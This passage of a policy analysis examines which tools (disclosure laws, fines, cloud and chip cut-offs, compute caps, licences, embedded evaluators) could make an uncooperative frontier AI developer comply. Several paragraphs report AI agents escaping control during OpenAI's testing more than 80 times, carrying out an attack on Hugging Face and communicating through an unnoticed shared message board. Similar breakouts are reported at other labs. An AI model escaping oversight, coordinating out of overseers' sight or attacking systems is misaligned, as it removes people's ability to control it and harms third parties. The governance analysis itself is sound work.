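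The title of Bonta's complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger the community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that its testing was safe. OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and take any profits from the conduct.

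According to the complaint, OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The company's spokesman disputed this, telling Boone that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also complained that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab had found. The breakouts at Anthropic and Meta support his point, though they don't excuse a failure to monitor the agents.

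The older laws fill some of the gaps in SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but the state may be able to count thousands of violations, and a court can order a company to change how it works. Bonta could also compare OpenAI's conduct with its many public promises about safe testing. The deception claim would be weaker against a developer that had made no promises, but the nuisance claim would still be available.

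Nuisance claims can take many years. California counties and cities used one against lead paint makers in a case that began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. Bonta's suit could move faster, and OpenAI might change its practices to settle it. But SB 53 was supposed to reduce the need for such improvised cases.

Private groups are trying the same route. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in November 2026, citing the companies' own warnings about AI as evidence of the danger. Private plaintiffs cannot collect penalties under SB 53, and under the Unfair Competition Law they must show that they lost money or property, not just that they have a general fear of an AI disaster.

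### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws modelled partly on California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to all three. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers.

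The office may matter more than the higher penalty. Its staff can compare frameworks and learn to recognize weak ones, whereas California splits the work between an emergency agency and an attorney general with many other duties. But a $3 million penalty is still trivial to a frontier developer, and a framework with vague promises is still hard to violate. A company that operates in all three states will probably follow the shortest deadline and the broadest definition of an incident everywhere.

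Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect that California's early decisions about how much detail to demand in frameworks and how to sort incident reports will influence other governments. If California accepts frameworks with little detail in the first few years, other states may find it hard to ask for more.

### xAI's suit over training data

A developer can also challenge a disclosure law in court. At the end of December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, a separate law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation, would force it to speak against its will, and was unclear about how much detail to give.

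xAI's concern about trade secrets has some merit, because the choice of training data affects how good a model is and a competitor could learn from a detailed list of sources. But xAI had to show that this law would force it to reveal real secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally. The judge also rejected xAI's free-speech argument, though the ruling was preliminary and didn't settle whether the law is constitutional. Before the ruling, xAI had published a statement that named no dataset, which made it harder to argue that complying would expose anything valuable.

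Musk's social media company, X, had more success against a different disclosure law. In September 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X in its challenge to a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court thought the law probably forced X to express opinions on controversial subjects.

These rulings suggest that a disclosure law is safest when it requires facts, such as test scores, dates and the number of times an agent escaped. SB 53 is harder to classify because it requires a developer to explain how it "approaches" catastrophic risk. A company that considers such risks exaggerated could argue that California is forcing it to discuss them on the state's terms. California could answer that the company may describe whatever procedures it has chosen, and may redact trade secrets if it explains why and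 keeps the full text for five years. This freedom helps the law survive in court, but it also lets a developer satisfy the law with very little.

Requiring a licence could help a state justify stronger duties on AI developers. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the government could disclose certain data from the pesticide maker Monsanto without paying for it, because the company had submitted the data to get permission to sell its products and knew the government might release it. A state that required permission to release a frontier model could make a similar argument, but SB 53 has no such requirement.

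### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A developer with allies in the federal government could therefore use such a contract to avoid part of the law.

| Proposal | What it asks of developers | What a developer that refused would face |
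|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Take part in a federal testing programme and hand over information on request | A ban on release and at least $1 million a day |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Outside evaluation | A block on the model if the government proves an imminent catastrophic risk in court |
| Dario Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the company and a waiting period | Government power to block risky training |
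| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Agree with other labs on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability | No legal sanction unless a government makes the limits binding |

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill is the toughest on a developer that refuses to comply. Its minimum fine of $1 million a day would total $90 million over three months. A company that expected to dominate the market might pay that for a three-month lead, so the bill's ban on release would matter more than the fine. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and have to be reintroduced.

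Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, so a developer could look for a lenient one, much as X replaced its auditor after a critical report. It would also override some state laws, a provision that Anthropic said was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

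The draft's court test would cause the most trouble with an uncooperative developer, because the government would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent while the developer held most of the evidence about its model. A model that can help design a pathogen may be extremely dangerous even if nobody misuses it for a year, and it's unclear whether a judge would call that risk imminent. Anthropic has understandable reasons to want a judge involved, since the Commerce Department suspended its Fable 5 model overnight without one. A lower threshold than imminent catastrophe would keep judicial review and still let the government act in time.

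Amodei went further the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, which SB 53 doesn't control. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside the company would give the government information that a hostile developer would never publish, and a refusal to let them in would be obvious immediately. But the evaluators would still need to know about every important training run, and a developer determined to cheat could do the crucial work at a site they never saw.

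OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that developers agree on a series of capability limits and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Even with a perfect measure, the agreement would not bind a developer that stayed outside it, and that developer could catch up while the others held back. If the others tried to punish it, they could face the antitrust problems that already worry company lawyers.

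### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of this idea in 1971, arguing that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Critics had made the same objection to Altman's licensing proposal in 2023.

Possible conflicts of interest give some reason for suspicion. Anthropic was circulating the text of a law that would regulate it. Experts also move between policy work, government and AI companies. The Carnegie report discloses that one member of its writing group now works at Anthropic, another works at the California agency that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. This doesn't show that they wrote anything dishonest, but people who may want jobs at AI companies could find it harder to recommend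 rules that those companies oppose.

Regulatory capture doesn't explain the proposals very well. The state laws exempt small companies from most of their duties. A waiting period before a much stronger model is used to help build its successor would mostly slow the leaders, including Anthropic, and give others time to catch up. The American Enterprise Institute, which generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

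The stronger evidence of regulatory capture concerns weak rules. Industry lobbying helped narrow SB 53, and Anthropic's leaked draft would have replaced some state laws while making it hard for the government to block a model. Established companies benefit from rules like these because they can say the government regulates them without changing much themselves. A developer that rejects safety norms benefits even more, because it faces the same weak rules and has made fewer promises that anyone could enforce.

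## Which tools work without the developer's cooperation

SB 53 and similar laws depend on developers to write honest documents and report their own accidents. Some authorities in the earlier cases needed much less cooperation from the company. The FCC told other carriers to cut off phone companies that ignored it, and Brazil's Supreme Court told internet providers to block X. A hostile developer can frustrate a tool only if the tool requires something from the developer, so it is useful to compare tools by how much they require.

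### The cases side by side

| Tool and case | What it needed from the company | Time until conduct changed | Whether the change lasted | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties (xAI in California and the EU) | Honest documents | New frameworks appeared just before the legal dates | Partly; the 2026 version dropped its numerical limits | SB 53 and the EU's AI Act |
| Fines (X in the EU, 4chan in Britain) | Payment, or property to seize | X: over 2½ years after its duties began; 4chan: no change | X's new label remains, and its other changes are due in January 2027 | Fines under the AI Act and state laws |
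| Third-party cut-off (robocall carriers) | Nothing | Two business days after the final order, often after months of warnings | Often, but owners can return under new names | Cloud companies or app stores refusing service |
| Supply denial (ZTE) | Nothing | Under four weeks | Doubtful; the ban ended within three months, and a judge later found a probation violation | Chip makers refusing sales |
| Market blocking (X in Brazil) | Nothing for the block itself, but X had to want its users back | Three weeks | X met the court's terms; its later record is less clear | Blocking a chatbot's website and app |
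| Growth cap (Wells Fargo) | Accurate figures on its size, then years of repairs | Three years to an accepted plan, over seven to the end of the cap | Probably, but the cap ended only in 2025 | A limit on computing power |
| Monitors (Binance) | Access to staff and records | Unclear | In doubt; prosecutors are investigating again | Evaluators inside the company |
| Personal liability (Binance's founder) | A defendant the court could reach | Eight months from the first lawsuit to a guilty plea | He gave up the top job and later received a pardon | A named executive who answers for each release |
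| Direct order (Anthropic's Fable 5) | Full obedience | Hours | The government withdrew the order after 18 days | Already an AI case |

These cases are prominent, so they don't show how often any tool works. A company that complies after one phone call from a regulator rarely makes the news. Several of these companies also faced pressure from more than one authority, so a single tool may explain only part of the result.

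A cut-off can stop a company from doing something, but it can't make the company do anything new. The ban on ZTE halted the company's business without its cooperation, but the new managers and compliance team came from a settlement that ZTE had to accept and carry out. An authority dealing with a frontier developer will often want a safety test, a repair or an honest account of an accident, which only the developer can supply. A cut-off is therefore most useful for stopping a dangerous activity, or as a threat that makes the developer willing to negotiate.

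### What a fine costs a developer that earns $1 billion a week

Imagine a developer with $52 billion in yearly revenue, or $1 billion a week. It takes in about $99,000 a minute.

| Penalty | Cost to this developer | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum for one violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 10 minutes |
| Maximum for a repeat violation in New York | $3 million | 30 minutes |
| A fine the size of X's in the EU | About $140 million | 1 day |
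| Maximum under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (3%) | $1.56 billion | 11 days |
| Maximum under the EU's nudification ban (7%) | $3.64 billion | 25 days |
| Maximum under Britain's Online Safety Act (10%) | $5.2 billion | 36 days |

Fixed penalties also deter a developer less as it grows. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed penalties that would be based on a developer's worldwide revenue and increase with repeated violations. Such penalties would at least grow with the company.

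Revenue is only a rough measure of what a developer would lose by obeying. Suppose a safety test would delay its next model by 13 weeks, and the model would raise revenue by 10%. The delay would cost $1.3 billion in sales. If the developer keeps 40% of those sales after paying for computing power and other costs, it would lose $520 million in profit, a third of the maximum 3% fine. Running the test would then be the better choice if the developer thought the chance of that fine was above one in three. But if the model would raise revenue by 30%, the lost profit would be $1.56 billion, the same as the fine, and skipping the test would leave the developer no worse off than running it, even if the fine were certain.

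A regulator would have to guess at these percentages, and the cost of delay could be much higher or lower. The developer would keep selling its older models during the 13 weeks, and many customers would wait for the new one, but others might switch to a rival permanently. A developer that uses its best model to help build the next one could also fall behind by more than 13 weeks. The cost would be much lower if its rivals had to run the same test, because nobody could overtake it while it waited.

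### Cloud companies and chip makers

Many AI developers rent computing power from cloud companies, which could help enforce rules on them as phone carriers do for the FCC. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that these companies record how much computing power each customer uses, verify who their customers are and what they are doing, and restrict service for customers that break the rules. They could also refuse to run a model that lacks a required licence. An earlier paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), takes its central idea from the requirement that banks check their customers' identities.

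A Just Security article discusses the few companies further up the supply chain that make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, including Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. It suggests that governments make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a serious risk assessment.

No American law clearly lets a regulator cut off a domestic developer's access to chips or cloud computing. Export controls can stop chip sales to a foreign company, but they mostly don't cover sales between two American companies inside the country. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and report certain large training runs, but only for foreign customers.

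The Pentagon came close to cutting Anthropic off from cloud services in February 2026, when it barred its contractors from all business with the company. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, called this "the equivalent of the death penalty for Claude" because Anthropic depends on large cloud companies to train and run its models (Defense One, 2026). A judge later ruled that the defence secretary had no legal power to impose the wider ban.

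The suppliers would have been reluctant to enforce a cutoff against Anthropic, because they would have lost a major customer and damaged their own investment. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic while also supplying the military (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

A developer that relies on its own data centres can't be cut off by a cloud company. xAI runs its own centres in and around Memphis, and Google even designs its own AI chips. The know-your-customer paper considers extending its scheme to companies that use their own computing power, which would have to monitor themselves and keep records, but leaves the question to further research. Self-monitoring would be weak against a developer that has contempt for the regulator.

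Denying the developer new chips would work better, though slowly. ZTE needed new parts for every phone, but a developer can keep using the chips it already has for years. It would fall behind as competitors bought newer ones, but in the meantime it could finish and release the model that worried the authorities.

A complete cut-off would also hurt many bystanders. After the Fable 5 order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to search for the model in their internal tools, coding systems and automated agents. Some companies might have been using it only through another supplier's product. An authority could limit this damage by letting cloud companies keep running a developer's existing models and cutting off only the training of new ones.

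### A limit on computing power

A limit on computing power would pressure a developer in the way the growth cap pressured Wells Fargo. Just Security suggests licences for training runs above a set size. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. Both ideas concern leading developers generally, so using a cap to punish one company would go beyond them.

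American law does not cap training compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies only to report their largest training runs, and the Trump administration rescinded it. The EU uses training compute to decide which models have systemic risk but sets no upper limit.

A developer could easily dispute a cap on the computing power used in each training run, or avoid it by moving work into a category the regulator had failed to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask what a regulator should count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run from a saved copy, or let a finished model keep learning from its users. It can also improve a model's performance by giving it more computing power when it answers a question. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat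 many larger ones at coding and almost certainly fell below the training threshold in a California bill from that year.

A regulator could avoid most of these arguments by limiting the total number and power of the chips a company uses for any purpose. The Fed did something similar when it capped Wells Fargo's total assets instead of judging individual loans. If a developer started with the same computing power as its competitors and stayed fixed while theirs doubled every year, it would have a quarter of theirs after two years. As with Wells Fargo, the pressure would grow the longer the developer refused to fix its failings.

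A freeze would make defiance expensive, but it would not stop a developer that already had enough chips to build a dangerous model. A developer with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53, in about 29 days. It could therefore train about a dozen models of that size each year without buying another chip, and better methods could make each one more capable than the last.

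A developer with its own data centres could understate how many chips it had, or rent more abroad through an affiliate. But a large site would be hard to hide. Environmental campaigners, for example, counted xAI's turbines from aerial photographs. Electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing a site can do, but inspectors would have to go inside to learn what the chips were doing.

### App stores

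Apple and Google run the main app stores for phones outside China, and British courts can order them to block a service. In the United States, a 2024 law barred app stores from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Apple and Google removed the app in January 2025, then restored it the next month after the Justice Department assured them they would not face penalties.

South Korea had more success with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there at the privacy regulator's request. The app returned to the stores about ten weeks later, in late April, after the company had changed its privacy terms. Because DeepSeek cooperated, the case provides little evidence about how to deal with a developer that refuses.

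Removing an app from app stores also has little effect on most of a developer's business. People can still use a chatbot in a web browser, and business customers usually connect their own software directly to the model. An authority might have an app removed to protect children or personal data, but that wouldn't stop the developer from training a dangerous model.

### Licences for companies instead of models

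Drug regulators approve each product, while bank regulators supervise the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Rules about individual models could miss similar failures inside an AI developer, such as letting a spy steal a valuable training method or not noticing that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems.

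Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open which duties those companies should have and don't specifically call for a licence. If a legislature added a licence requirement, the regulator could threaten the developer's whole frontier business instead of arguing about one model at a time.

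A rule that applies to developers who spend above a set amount has a clear advantage against a hostile developer over one that applies only once a model shows a dangerous ability, because the second gives the developer a reason not to look for that ability. The spending rule would also cover well-funded start-ups with few sales, which SB 53 largely misses.

The threshold could still miss an unusually efficient developer. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research, staff and chip purchases. Companies could also divide their spending among affiliates, so a legislature would have to treat closely related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect lawmakers to adjust a spending threshold occasionally, but less often than one based on the models themselves.

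No American regulator currently has the power to license frontier developers. A licensing law would apply even to companies that own their data centres, but a company could ignore it and keep operating, as Binance did for years without the registrations it needed. The regulator would then have to go to court, and enforcement might also depend on banks, suppliers and business customers refusing to deal with the unlicensed developer.

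### Evaluators inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and suggests METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as one possible evaluator. Anthropic committed to the plan in September 2026 and had begun working with evaluators by November.

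Anthropic's example doesn't bind other developers. US regulators have no general power to place evaluators inside a developer that refuses them, but a settlement or court order could require it, as with the monitors at ZTE and Binance. The EU's AI Office can demand access to evaluate a model, but that is much weaker than stationing an evaluator at the company.

Evaluators also need the power to delay a release, or need someone with that power to act on their reports. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticises a proposed framework that would make developers submit to a government evaluation before each release. The evaluator could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran past its deadline. A hostile developer might get past the evaluation just by answering questions slowly until the deadline passed.

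The institute adds that the framework relies on private assessors, an industry that someone would have to build from scratch. It argues that government staff could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess. The argument seems right for a developer that rejects oversight, because a private assessor would have to worry about losing the contract.

A developer that rents computing power would be easier to check, since evaluators could compare its list of training runs with the cloud company's records. A developer with its own data centres would control both sets of records. The law could at least penalise any refusal of access automatically from the first day, for example by freezing the developer's computing power.

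### Harm before anyone can act

Most of these comparisons depend on an authority noticing the conduct in time to stop much of the harm. A robocaller or a badly run bank usually does its damage over months, so even a slow regulator can prevent some of it. The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew about it. If the FCC's two-day deadline for blocking a carrier had started when the attack did, it would have expired shortly before the attack ended.

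In September 2026, Amodei wrote that within six to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei heads a competing company, and the Hugging Face attack itself did little economic harm. But if his forecast is even roughly right, a sanction imposed after the first serious incident could be too late.

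The danger may also arise before a developer sells anything. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that the company discovered this only after the Hugging Face attack. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. Such a developer might have no outside customers for that model, so blocking its website or removing its app would accomplish nothing.

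The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model widely inside the company before doing so. The institute also found no data from xAI on whether xAI's models could carry out AI research. Only evaluators, inspections or an honest report from the developer would give an authority this information early enough to act on it.

### Weights that nobody can recall

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and anyone could download them. Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 through their cloud services within two weeks. If a government had later found the model dangerous, it could have ordered these companies to stop, but not the people who had saved their own copies. The full model needs expensive hardware, but DeepSeek also released smaller versions that run on an ordinary laptop. A user with some technical skill can retrain one of these models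 to answer requests it was meant to refuse.

Western authorities also have difficulty influencing DeepSeek through its own promises. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek had not published a safety framework, and attributed the company's rating largely to Chinese regulation. The Chinese government could stop a release in advance, while a foreign government can mainly try to slow the next model by restricting DeepSeek's access to chips. Just Security cites Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, as arguing that such controls only delay the eventual spread of technology.

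For open weights, the useful time to intervene is before publication. An authority might have to block a release on evidence that the model could cause serious harm, without proof that anyone had used it that way. Wrongly blocking a release would harm researchers and small companies, who rely on open models they can study and adapt.

### Governments that need the developer

The Fed could restrict Wells Fargo without losing a tool it needed for its own work. Governments are in a weaker position with frontier developers because they are also customers. Just Security writes that a government still needs the leading AI companies even if it won't regulate them. When the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sensors for American troops. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the military would have to adapt quickly if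 the ban went ahead.

A developer whose models the government depends on may reasonably doubt that it would ever be shut down. Officials could make the threat more credible by keeping a second supplier ready and ensuring that important systems can switch between models. They can also use their purchases as leverage, since several developers, including xAI and Mistral, are seeking military work. A contract could require outside testing and access for evaluators from the start, when the developer wants the business and the government doesn't yet depend on its models.
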